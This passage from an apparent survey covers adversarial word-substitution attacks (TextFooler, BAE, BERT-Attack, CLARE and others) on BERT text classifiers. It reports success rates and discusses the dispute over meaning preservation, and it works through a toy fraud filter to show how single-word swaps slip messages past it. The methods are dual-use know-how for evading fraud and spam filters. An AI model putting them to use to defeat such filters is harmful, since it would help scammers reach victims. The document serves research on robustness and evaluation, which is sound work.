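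TextFooler also changed one word more than it needed to. "Urgent cable transfer" would have passed at 0.48. TextFooler missed it because it ranks the words before checking the available replacements and never undoes a change. Xu and colleagues counted the share of such attacks' successes that change only one word. That share is therefore a lower bound on the share of texts for which one word would have been enough.

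The table gives TextFooler's results against BERT classifiers of 2019.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News stories | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Full film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
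| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

TextFooler usually changes more than one word. The shares of words changed in the table come to about three words in a film-review sentence, 13 in a full review and 100 in a news article. It makes roughly five to eight queries per word of text. Older networks did worse than BERT. An LSTM's accuracy on full film reviews fell from 89.8% to 0.3%.

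The news articles were the hardest to attack because, although Jin and colleagues could easily make the classifier call a real article fake, making it call a fake one real was much harder. An attacker trying to get past a fraud filter also has to make something fake pass as real, but one data set of news articles isn't enough to show whether fraud filters behave the same way.

The altered texts also transferred poorly to other classifiers. When Jin and colleagues gave two older networks the film reviews that had fooled BERT, the networks labelled 84% and 85% of them correctly. Altered inference pairs transferred better, with two other networks labelling only 55% to 58% correctly. At least with film reviews, an attacker who wants reliable results has to query the target classifier, unlike an attacker using the universal triggers of Wallace and colleagues.

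### Ranking words by their best replacement

Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), which Ren and colleagues published in 2019, avoids the mistake in the toy example. As Yoo and colleagues describe it, PWWS scores each word by multiplying two changes in the classifier's output, one from replacing the word with an unknown-word marker and the other from replacing it with the best available substitute.

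In the toy filter, an unknown word has no weight, so the first number is the same as for deletion. The product is 0.29 × 0.09, or about 0.03, for "urgent" and 0.22 × 0.19, or about 0.04, for "wire". PWWS so starts with "wire" and gets the message through with one change. But it has to test every replacement for every word before it can rank the words. If "transfer" also has one candidate, the attack needs eight queries instead of seven, and the difference grows with the length of the text and the number of candidates.

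### Asking a language model for the replacement

TextFooler takes its candidate replacements from a fixed table of embeddings, so it offers the same ones for a word in every context. The similarity check removes only some of the unsuitable candidates. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

Two attacks published in April 2020 instead get their candidates from a masked language model, a model such as BERT that is trained to predict words hidden from a sentence. In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) rank the words by deletion, as TextFooler does. They then hide each word in turn and use BERT to find the 50 most likely words to fill the gap. They say that for "The restaurant service was poor", a synonym list might include "broke" for "poor", while a choice based on context might be "terrible".

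The results read better because the model proposes words that people often write in that position. Human raters found BAE's replacements more natural than TextFooler's. But the model doesn't use the hidden word in its prediction, so the candidates need not share its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the food was good", for which BERT may propose "bad". If the classifier then changes its answer from positive to negative, it is correct, but the attack would count this as a success. BAE tries to prevent such cases by requiring a similarity score of at least 0.8 and the same part of speech. Opposites can still pass both checks, because "good" and "bad" are both adjectives and embeddings often place opposites close together.

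BERT-Attack, a program by Li, Ma and colleagues, leaves the original word in the sentence when it uses BERT to generate candidates, so that the predictions stay closer to the word's meaning. In their example, "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well if "cat" were hidden. Leaving the words visible also saves time, because one run of BERT gives candidates for every position in the text. For words that BERT splits into pieces, the program tries combinations of pieces and keeps the most plausible ones.

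BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms from its candidate words in sentiment classification, but not in other tasks. BERT-Attack acknowledges that the candidates can still be antonyms or unrelated words. In one inference example, the premise "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies", and the classifier no longer found that it contradicted the claim that all of the rooms have balconies. The change alters the premise's meaning, though it doesn't obviously change the correct answer.

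On full film reviews, BERT-Attack cut BERT's accuracy to 11.4%, slightly lower than TextFooler did. It changed 4.4% of the words and made 454 queries, compared with TextFooler's 1,134. The difference in the number of words changed was largest on the long news articles, where BERT-Attack changed about ten words per article and TextFooler changed about a hundred.

When BAE only replaced words, it was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of seven data sets. It did better when Garg and Ramakrishnan added insertions. On film-review sentences, accuracy fell to 44% with BAE's replacements only, 31% with TextFooler, and 20% when BAE could either replace a word or insert one beside it.

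### Inserting and merging words

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) took this further in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* with CLARE, which can replace a word, insert a new one anywhere, or merge two neighbouring words into one, as when "New York" becomes "York". In each case a masked language model fills the gap. The filler must have a probability above 0.5% and give a similarity score above 0.7, according to *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), which reuses CLARE's settings. CLARE finds the best change at every position, then applies the most damaging ones until the label changes. Like PWWS, it therefore considers the replacement when choosing the position.

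On news stories, CLARE succeeded against BERT 79.1% of the time and changed 6.1% of the words. BERT-Attack reached 63.4% and TextFooler 56.1% in the same tests. When Li, Zhang and colleagues limited CLARE to replacements, its success rate fell to 66.7%, so most of its lead over BERT-Attack came from having more kinds of change to choose from.

Inserting a word can also change a sentence's meaning. In one of CLARE's examples, a girl snaps her fingers and says a magic word, "but nothing happened". CLARE changed this to "but nothing unexpected happened", and the classifier's prediction changed from neutral to contradiction. The new sentence is still fluent, but it now implies that the spell may have worked.

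### Attacks on services and on labels alone

*TextBugger*, which Li, Ji and colleagues designed to attack real-world applications, mixes misspellings with word swaps. Jin and colleagues compared it with TextFooler on film reviews. TextBugger succeeded 86.7% of the time and changed 6.9% of the words, while TextFooler succeeded 99.7% of the time and changed 5.1%. The comparison used an LSTM trained on public data, so it doesn't measure how well a commercial service would resist either attack.

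*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack for services that return only a label. It picks 30% of the positions in a text at random and replaces the words there with random synonyms, one at a time, until the classifier makes a mistake. This usually changes more words than necessary, so the attack then restores original words, starting with those that bring back the most similarity, and stops when restoring another would also bring back the correct label. It then uses a genetic search to try to improve the result. Lowd and Meek's query attack on spam filters also looked for a message close to the threshold.

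### Why the success rates can't be compared

The same attack can have very different success rates in different papers. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences to 11.5%, while Garg and Ramakrishnan got 30.7% with the same attack on the same collection of sentences. The average similarity score was 0.65 in the first paper and 0.90 in the second, which suggests that Garg and Ramakrishnan set a stricter similarity threshold.

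TextFooler fooled classifiers more often when it had fewer limits on its replacement words. With its similarity check, it cut BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences to 11.5%. Without the check, it cut accuracy to 6.2%, but the replacements were worse. In one sentence, it replaced "place" with "mise" instead of "spot". When Li, Zhang and colleagues added a language model to reject words that didn't fit the context, TextFooler's success rate on news stories fell from 56.1% to 23.1%.

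They also loosened CLARE by removing the minimum probability it required from the masked language model. Its success rate rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, while the average similarity score fell from 0.76 to 0.61. This 16.6-point gain is larger than CLARE's lead over BERT-Attack. A new attack that also changes the constraints can therefore look like a major advance even if its search method is no better than the old one.

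Yoo and colleagues separated the two by running different search methods under the same rules. They took replacements from counter-fitted embeddings, WordNet, and HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by basic units of meaning. Every replacement had to match the original word's part of speech and pass an automatic similarity check, which differed by source. The table shows success rates against BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries in brackets.

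| Search method | Counter-fitted embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% (259) | 58.2% (395) | 95.1% (1,300) |
| Greedy search over all positions | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Genetic search | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
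| Beam search, keeping eight texts | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

The greedy search in the table tests every replacement at every position, makes the best change and repeats the process. Particle swarm search, from *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), moves a population of altered texts towards the best versions found so far.

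The rules for choosing replacements affect the success rate much more than the search method does. TextFooler's ranking succeeds on 34% of reviews with one source of replacements and 92% with another. With the strictest source, the best search method succeeds only 17 percentage points more often than the worst, and it makes more than 300 times as many queries. The genetic search did worse than the simple greedy search in all three columns, although it did slightly better on film-review sentences. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking the words when the attacker has little time or the text is long, and using beam search or particle swarm otherwise.

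Yoo and colleagues also tested word ranking, which Jin and colleagues had called crucial because BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences stayed at 68.3% when TextFooler took the words in random order. In Yoo and colleagues' tests, random order barely changed the attack's success rate with WordNet and lowered it by four points with the counter-fitted embeddings. The drop was large only with HowNet. The two papers probably differ because Jin and colleagues let the random version change only as many words as the ranked one, while Yoo and colleagues let it continue until it had tried every word. If so, ranking mainly reduces the number of words that the attack has to change. It doesn't necessarily save queries, because ranking the words by deleting each in turn takes one query per word.

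### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

The same problem affects two more recent papers. Waghela, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation*, describe a white-box attack called DCP that picks words by their gradients. It takes replacements from WordNet or a masked language model and repeats the process until the label changes. An objective function is meant to balance the damage against readability:

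L_adv = L_model + λ · L_sim,

where L_model is the classifier's loss, L_sim is the squared distance between the embeddings of the original and altered texts, and λ sets how much readability counts. The attacker wants to raise the first term and lower the second, so the formula should subtract the second term rather than add it.

Waghela and colleagues report that DCP cut BERT's accuracy on full film reviews to 7.4%, while BERT-Attack cut it to 11.4%. DCP also changed fewer words (2.7% compared with 4.4%) and made fewer queries (347 compared with 454). On news stories, DCP cut accuracy to 6.7% with a similarity score of 0.94, while BERT-Attack cut it to 10.6% with a score of 0.63.

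These gains are hard to attribute to the search. All of the BERT-Attack figures for these tasks, including BERT's accuracy before the attack, match to the last decimal those that Li, Ma and colleagues published in 2020. An independent run would be very unlikely to reproduce them all, so the comparison is probably between new results and old ones from a different classifier. DCP also uses gradients, which give it information that BERT-Attack doesn't have. Waghela and colleagues list removing common words and reducing words to their stems among their preparation steps, which would change the text before the attack begins.

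GAversary, the evolutionary attack of June 2026, needs only the classifier's output scores. Like the 2018 attack, it evolves a population of altered texts, but it finds replacements by hiding a word and estimating an embedding for the gap from up to four words on either side. It takes the words nearest to that estimate as candidates and keeps the one that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong label. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* compares GAversary with BAE and with A2T, which ranks words by gradients.

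GAversary cut BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE cut it to 36.5% and A2T to 59.8%. GAversary made 133 queries per text, about twice as many as BAE, and changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 13.7% for BAE. News stories were much harder to attack. BERT's accuracy on them fell from 95.1% to 73.2% under GAversary and to 81.6% under BAE.

Unlike BAE, GAversary has no part-of-speech or similarity requirement. It sometimes replaced "the" with "per", which a part-of-speech check should have caught. These looser rules probably explain much of GAversary's lead, since Yoo and colleagues found little advantage in genetic search when the rules were the same. But its average similarity score on the film-review sentences was 0.84, almost the same as BAE's 0.85, so a similarity check might not have rejected many of its texts. The experiments don't show how much of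 the lead comes from the looser rules and how much from the search method. Running GAversary's search with BAE's candidates and filters would help separate the two, and should take little extra work because both programs run in TextAttack, an open-source testing library.

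## The dispute over whether the altered sentences keep their meaning, 2020 to 2023

An attack program records a success when the classifier changes its label and the altered text passes the program's own automatic checks. Usually nobody reads the altered text. In one of TextFooler's successes, a film review's "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its label from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake. Critics of the attacks argue that in a large share of the recorded successes, the program similarly changed the sentence's meaning or garbled it, and the new label may well be right.

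The designers of the attacks had checked their altered sentences with human readers. Alzantot and colleagues reported that people labelled their altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. But Morris and colleagues pointed out that people tend to call two passages similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

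Morris and colleagues took 100 successful alterations for each combination of attack and data set. Ten paid raters saw each one beside the original, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The proposed pass mark was an average of 4. TextFooler's alterations averaged 3.28, and those of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack averaged 2.70.

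The attacks also damaged the grammar. LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's alterations and 32% of the genetic attack's, or 38% overall. Some were errors people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Raters asked to tell film-review sentences altered by TextFooler from genuine ones were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but they took 43% of the altered sentences for genuine.

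Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search method. They set its thresholds at the level where raters agreed, on average, that the text kept its meaning. A replacement word now needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original word, up from 0.5 in the version of TextFooler they ran, and the altered text needed a similarity score of at least 0.98. The altered text also could not contain any new errors that LanguageTool detected. The table shows the results against BERT.

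| Texts | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, stricter version | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Inference pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Inference pairs (MNLI, a second collection) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

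The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, mostly because of the word threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed only that threshold, success rose back to between 53% and 87%, while removing only the grammar check added less than two points. The attacks seem to depend much more on loose synonyms than on bad grammar.

Morris and colleagues also report results for ten film-review sentences chosen at random. TextFooler fooled BERT on nine of them, three times by changing a single word. One change turned "hardly memorable" into "just memorable", which reverses the point. Another turned "clever bits" into "clever smithereens". The third turned "a passable date film" into "a presentable date film", which most readers would probably accept. The stricter version succeeded on only one sentence, by replacing "bits" with "traits". It blocked the bad change from "hardly" to "just", but also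 the fairly harmless one from "passable" to "presentable".

### What the synonym lists contain

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked at where the bad replacements come from. PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS combines them into one list. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet lists "commend" for that sense. PWWS may instead write "I highly urge it", because WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate" for another sense of "recommend", to push for something.

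Chiang and Lee sorted 26,600 word replacements from 4,140 news stories that fooled BERT after PWWS altered them. Only 20% were synonyms for the original word in the sense the story used. Another 75% were synonyms for a different sense of the word, and about 4% were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense.

The other sources of candidates did worse. For words that TextFooler had replaced in news stories, Chiang and Lee took the top 30 candidates from the counter-fitted embeddings. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms for the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms for another sense and 1.55 were other forms of the word. WordNet doesn't list the remaining 27 as synonyms. When BERT proposed the candidates, an average of 0.08 were synonyms for the right sense with the original word hidden, and 0.14 with it visible.

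These counts probably make the candidates look worse than they are. Chiang and Lee treat a word as wrong if WordNet doesn't list it for that sense, and they used software to identify each word's sense. They also class other forms of a word as mostly ungrammatical, although the review that recommends a soundtrack instead is still grammatical after the swap of "film" for "films".

Human ratings of individual swaps are not much better, however. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports ratings of 100 word replacements from each of four attacks. Raters saw each replacement with a few surrounding words and scored from 1 to 7 whether it preserved the meaning. The share of replacements that averaged at least 5 ("somewhat agree") was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. BAE had the lowest share even though the version tested required the highest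 sentence similarity of the four, at 0.936.

### What a similarity score misses

An example in the documentation of *Fibber*, an open-source rewriting library from MIT's Data to AI Lab, shows how this can happen. The original review calls *The Avengers* "a good movie" and says every scene has something to watch, although the film is three hours long. Fibber produced five rewrites. Their similarity scores come from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model TextFooler also uses.

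| What the rewrite says about the film | Similarity score | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| Good, but "there is not enough to watch" | 0.95 | Negative |
| Good, and "still very watchable" | 0.94 | Positive |
| Good, but "never very interesting" | 0.93 | Negative |
| "Bad", but still something to watch | 0.91 | Negative |
| "Not a good movie", but still something to watch | 0.89 | Positive |

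All five rewrites would pass the threshold of 0.8 that Xu and colleagues set, and the stricter 0.878 in the version of TextFooler that Hauser and colleagues ran. The classifier changed its label for three of them, all of which had changed the review's verdict. The only rewrite that kept the review's meaning didn't fool the classifier. Each rewrite changes several words, but replacing only "good" with "bad" would leave more of the review intact and would probably score at least as high.

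The similarity score is high because the original and altered texts share most of their words. Chiang and Lee measured the score after replacing one to ten words in news stories. Antonyms lowered it about as much as synonyms did, and even random common words mostly left it above 0.8. They suggest that sentence encoders are not trained to distinguish sentences that share so many words. Morris (2020) adds in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that a single swap affects the score less as the text gets longer. A similarity threshold therefore offers the least protection when an attack changes one word in a long text.

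Comparing the embeddings of the original word and its replacement helps filter out opposites but does little against other bad replacements. Chiang and Lee measured how well the cosine similarity of counter-fitted embeddings separates synonyms for the right sense of a word from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.98 for opposites and 0.63 for synonyms for the wrong sense. It was 0.43 for other forms of the same word, because these tend to be closer to the original than its synonyms are. Raising the minimum word similarity therefore favours changes like "recommend" to "recommends".

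LanguageTool doesn't reliably catch such changes either. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 news texts, it reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. LanguageTool detected no errors introduced by the stricter version of TextFooler, but Chiang and Lee found that its alterations often contained wrong verb forms. The 38% error rate that Morris and colleagues reported for the original attacks may also be too low.

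In his later paper, Morris argues that an alteration that passes the checks may have fooled the similarity model instead of the classifier. In his example, the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down" becomes "Two women are standing down". The similarity model gives the two sentences a score of 0.93, high enough for an attack program to accept the change. The classifier correctly labels the original pair as entailment and the altered pair as contradiction.

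To see how common this is, Morris wrote a program that replaced at least three words in a text with their opposites while keeping the similarity score high. He compared it with an ordinary synonym attack at the same thresholds. The synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often, which he took as a sign that most recorded successes may be real errors by the classifier. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because his synonyms came from WordNet and he checked whether they suited the sentence using only the similarity score and a language model's estimate of how likely each word was there. One opposite should also be easier to get past a similarity check than three.

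Hauser and colleagues also found that the version of TextFooler they ran used the score to compare each altered text with the version just before it, not with the original, so small losses of meaning could add up unnoticed. When they made it compare with the original at the same threshold, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news stories and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. This flaw doesn't affect single-word changes, since the version before the first change is the original.

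### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

The most damaging figure in the dispute is Hauser and colleagues' estimate that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed didn't preserve meaning. They calculated it from the ratings of individual swaps; nobody rated the complete altered texts. If a share *p* of an attack's swaps are acceptable, and each swap is independent of the others, then

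share of attacks that keep the meaning ≈ the sum, over every number *n*, of (share of attacks that change *n* words) × *p*ⁿ.

For TextFooler, *p* is 0.24, which gives a pass rate of 24% for texts with one changed word, about 6% for two and about 1% for three. Most attacks change several words, so the average pass rate was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. The same arithmetic gives a failure rate of 76% for TextFooler's single-word changes, which is still high but much lower than its average of 96%.

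Hauser and colleagues think the assumption of independence overestimates how many attacks preserve meaning, because a reader is less likely to accept a text with many changes even if each is acceptable on its own. But some texts are easier to reword than others, and if good swaps tend to occur together in those texts, more attacks preserve meaning than the formula suggests.

A bigger difficulty is that a change of meaning needn't change the correct label. Replacing "Tuesday" with "Wednesday" in a match report makes it false, but it is still a sports story, so a classifier that then labels it business news is wrong. The 96% to 99% figure is therefore not the share of attacks in which the classifier was right.

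In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested whether people would still give altered texts their original label. They ran nine attacks on DistilBERT classifiers for film and Yelp reviews, then had 378 people judge a selection of the altered texts that had fooled the classifiers, mixed with unaltered texts. The participants gave 88.8% of the unaltered texts their original label, but only 71.9% of the altered ones, and the rate for altered texts varied widely between attacks.

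| Texts | Share that people gave the original label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |

With two labels to choose from, 55% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. BAE and CLARE, which take their replacements from a masked language model, often changed what the review said, so many of their recorded successes were not classifier errors. TextFooler's result did not differ significantly from the result for unaltered texts. The same participants gave it only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning, but they could still tell whether the reviewer liked the film. The objection that the new label may be correct is therefore fairly weak for TextFooler's attacks on sentiment classifiers.

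The number of changed words made no measurable difference to whether people gave the original label, so changing only one word doesn't guarantee that the label survives, as "hardly" and "just" show. People were, however, more likely to suspect a computer when an attack had changed more words. The study covered only sentiment in texts of up to 50 words, and its sample was chosen to include roughly equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts, so the averages don't show what an attack typically produces.

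Hauser and colleagues also argued that BERT is robust because the attacks are easy to stop. They trained it on additional texts with randomly replaced words, then had it classify eight randomly reworded copies of each incoming text and added up the scores. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 3.9% on news stories and from 90% to 4.4% on Yelp reviews, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. PWWS and BERT-Attack, with a word-similarity threshold added, also succeeded less than 5% of the time. However, the attacks never queried the complete system, whereas a real attacker would. The result is also weak evidence about meaning, because the same procedure could block a swap that fully preserves a sentence's meaning.

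### What an attacker needs

Some researchers think both sides set the wrong requirements. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that security research should use security tasks and start from real attackers' goals. A fraudster doesn't need elegant prose or an exact paraphrase. "Pressing cable transfer" is poor English, but most people would understand that someone wants money quickly. Chen and colleagues propose a simple attack based on rules of thumb, and report that it has more practical value than earlier methods.

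Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that spam, phishing and fake news have to convince a human reader after they get past the filter, and that awkward wording can make that reader suspicious. Their participants suspected 60% of the altered texts, and 21% of the unaltered ones, of having been altered by a computer. But they had read in the questionnaire that some of the texts would be altered. People skimming their email are probably less alert, so the 60% likely overstates how often a victim would notice.

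Even a careless attacker has to preserve the details that a message depends on. *Q-FAKER* (2025) gives an example in which BERT-Attack changed the name "frevert" to "frucg". That change may not matter in an advert for cheap drugs, but it could ruin a message that impersonates a colleague.

Another reply is that some attacks survive the stricter rules. Morris and colleagues' version of TextFooler still succeeded on between 5% and 15% of texts, which may be enough for a fraudster who sends thousands of messages. The true rate could also be higher, because the thresholds reject good swaps along with bad ones. Hauser and colleagues make this criticism themselves, since their raters accepted some replacements that scored well below 0.9. They would prefer a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid examples to one of 80% to 90% with nonsensical words.

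Human judgements are not very reliable, though. When Morris and colleagues had ten people rate an alteration, on average only about five chose the most common of the five possible answers. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many raters agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, apparently because both words fit the same contexts. Hauser and colleagues had to add a note explaining the difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants rejected the original label for 11% of unaltered texts. An average rating of 3.28 may therefore reflect a mixture of good alterations, bad ones and misread questions.

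### Language models as judges of meaning

A large language model could replace the similarity score. It would probably detect an alteration that changed "a good film" to "a bad film", and it could check thousands of altered texts at little cost. But Morris's argument about similarity models applies to any model used as a judge. A search that tries thousands of alterations and keeps those that pass will tend to find the judge's mistakes as well as the classifier's. A language model that both writes and judges the alterations may also miss its own errors. The judge's verdicts would need to be checked against human ratings of the texts that the attack produces, since ratings of ordinary paraphrases would not reveal these mistakes.

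Recent attack papers still use the older measures. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) reports scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder, and its comparison figures for BERT-Attack on inference pairs average only 0.40 to 0.55. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which uses several language models together to write attacks, requires an adversarial sentence to preserve the original meaning. This is the usual definition, and it doesn't specify how to check that the meaning is preserved.

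### What a valid test needs

A tester first has to state the attacker's purpose, because it determines what the altered text must preserve. A scam message, for example, must still persuade someone to send money. If the test is for ordinary variation in wording, with no attacker, the altered text should be something a person might naturally write.

The tester needs to measure label preservation by having people label the altered texts without seeing the originals. Suppose an attack has a success rate of 80%, and people still give 70% of its successful altered texts the original label. The attack has found real errors on about 56% of the texts. The classifier may be vulnerable on more texts than that, because most attacks stop at the first alteration that fools it and might have found one that kept the label if they had continued. People should also label some unaltered texts, so that their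 ordinary disagreements with the data set aren't mistaken for label changes caused by the attack.

Similarity thresholds should be based on human ratings of the same kind of text and set separately for each similarity model. The 0.98 threshold that Morris and colleagues chose applies to a BERT sentence encoder and may be wrong for another model. Raters should see the changed words highlighted and answer a question about meaning, with a few obvious pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" mixed in to catch careless answers. Chiang and Lee also recommend checking the candidate words before running the attack, and testing grammar checkers and sentence encoders on the strange sentences that attacks produce.

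Judging fluency also requires human readers. LanguageTool found errors in only 18% of Dyrmishi and colleagues' altered texts, while participants saw new errors in 41%. Comparing each altered text with its original matters because film reviews and phone messages contain many mistakes before any attack.

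## Measuring the power of a single word, 2021 to 2025

A classifier can withstand an attack on a test sentence and still fail on a sentence that differs from it by one word. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that labels "a deep and meaningful film" the same way when "film" becomes "movie". In a similar sentence that ends in "moving film", the same swap reverses the label. A test of only the original sentence would count the classifier as robust to the swap.

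Most attacks search for a swap that fools the classifier on a given sentence, but Zhang and colleagues choose the swap first and then search for a sentence where it works. Their program looks up synonyms for the words in a test sentence and picks the pair whose words get the most different probabilities when each is submitted alone. It then hides the sentence's words one at a time and uses DistilBERT to propose up to 20 replacements for each. The new sentences have to sound natural, but they can differ in meaning from the original because each is a new starting point with its own correct label. The program submits every new sentence twice, once with each synonym, and stops if the classifier's labels differ. If none do, it keeps the 20 sentences that came closest and changes another word in each, up to six words per sentence.

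On film-review sentences classified by BERT, the search found a vulnerable sentence near 98.7% of the test sentences. Against the same classifier, the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues succeeded on 41.0% and BAE on 61.5%. The search also worked on four older kinds of classifier that had been specially trained to resist these same synonyms. Against them, the genetic attack succeeded on 23% to 56% of sentences, while the new search found a vulnerable neighbour for 77.5% to 96.2%. It usually changed only one or two words, about 1.3 on average.

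The high success rates are not very surprising, because any classifier that treats two synonyms differently will change its label for some sentences when one replaces the other, and a search allowed to change the meaning can move towards those sentences. In the toy fraud filter, "wire" and "bank" differ in weight by 0.8, so replacing "wire" with "bank" gets any message through that contains "wire" and scores less than 0.8 above the threshold. The figure of 1.3 words is more informative than the success rates because it shows how close the vulnerable sentences are to ordinary ones.

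Some of the vulnerable sentences may also be hard for people. One test review compared a film to "a bad high school production of grease". Zhang and colleagues changed "grease" to "musicals". Replacing "bad" with "unhealthy", a poor synonym there, then moved the classifier from 60% negative to 67% positive. They also had people judge the sentiment of 100 successful cases before and after the synonym swap. The judgement stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences but only 71% of the constructed ones.

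They used the same method to measure the average effect of a swap. To check a classifier for gender bias, they replaced "actor" with "actress" and recorded the change in the probability of a positive review. They kept only test sentences where the swap had almost no effect, which left two for this pair. The average change was slightly negative on those two sentences but positive on 141,780 variants with up to three other words changed. Two sentences were too few to show even the direction of the effect, which is a good reason to average over many when measuring a word's effect.

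### One-word changes in earlier attacks

Zhang and colleagues fixed both words of the swap, while a group at MIT fixed only the new word and asked how many sentences' classifications it could flip, whichever word it replaced. Xu had already proposed attacking with a single word of "high-adversarial-capacity" in his February 2023 doctoral thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*. Xu and colleagues posted a paper on the idea in January 2024, and *Expert Systems* published it in July 2025.

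The first step was to count how many words TextFooler, BAE and CLARE changed in each successful attack. On news stories, one-word changes made up 17% of TextFooler's successes against BERT, 36% of BAE's and 39% of CLARE's. On film reviews, the shares were 49%, 67% and 66%. The difference makes sense, since a short review may contain only one word of praise or blame, while a news story usually has many words that point to its topic.

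The same words also kept appearing in different altered sentences, as "online" did in business stories. Xu and colleagues point out that both patterns help an attacker. Changing fewer words leaves a sentence closer to the original, and an attacker who already knows a powerful word doesn't have to query the classifier to find out which words in each text matter.

### Flip capability and single-word robustness

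Xu and colleagues define two measures. The flip capability of a word, κ (kappa), is the share of correctly classified sentences that the word can flip:

κ(w) = correctly classified sentences that w can flip / all correctly classified sentences.

A word can flip a sentence if, in at least one position, replacing the original word with it makes the classifier give a wrong label.

The single-word robustness of a classifier, ρ (rho), covers the whole vocabulary. It pairs every correctly classified sentence with every word and counts the pairs in which the word can't flip the sentence from any position:

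ρ = sentence-word pairs with no flip / all sentence-word pairs.

The toy fraud filter is small enough that both can be calculated by hand. Suppose its vocabulary is "urgent" (1.2), "wire" (0.9), "transfer" (0.6) and "bank" (0.1), with a bias of −2.0 as before, and it has labelled three messages correctly.

| Message and correct label | urgent | wire | transfer | bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Urgent wire transfer" (fraud) | no | no | no | flip |
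| "Urgent bank wire transfer" (fraud) | no | no | no | flip |
| "Wire transfer" (harmless) | flip | no | no | no |
| κ | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Replacing "urgent" with "bank" flips both fraudulent messages, lowering their scores from 0.7 to −0.4 and from 0.8 to −0.3. Replacing "transfer" with "urgent" flips the harmless message, because "wire urgent" scores 0.1. Three of the 12 pairs produce a flip, so ρ = 9/12 = 0.75. The four κ values average (1/3 + 0 + 0 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.25, which equals 1 − ρ.

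This relation always holds. Let N be the number of sentences, V the number of words in the vocabulary and F the total number of flips in the table. A word's κ is the number of flips in its column divided by N, so all the κ values add up to F/N, and their mean is F/(N × V). The share of pairs without a flip is 1 − F/(N × V). Therefore

ρ = 1 − the mean of κ over the vocabulary.

For the same table, a search with no rules on meaning would have an attack success rate of 100%, because each of the three messages is flipped by at least one word. The success rate counts rows that contain at least one flip, while ρ counts all the cells. Both measures also mix the two directions of error. A bank that cares mainly about missed fraud would want κ for the fraudulent messages alone, which is 100% for the word "bank".

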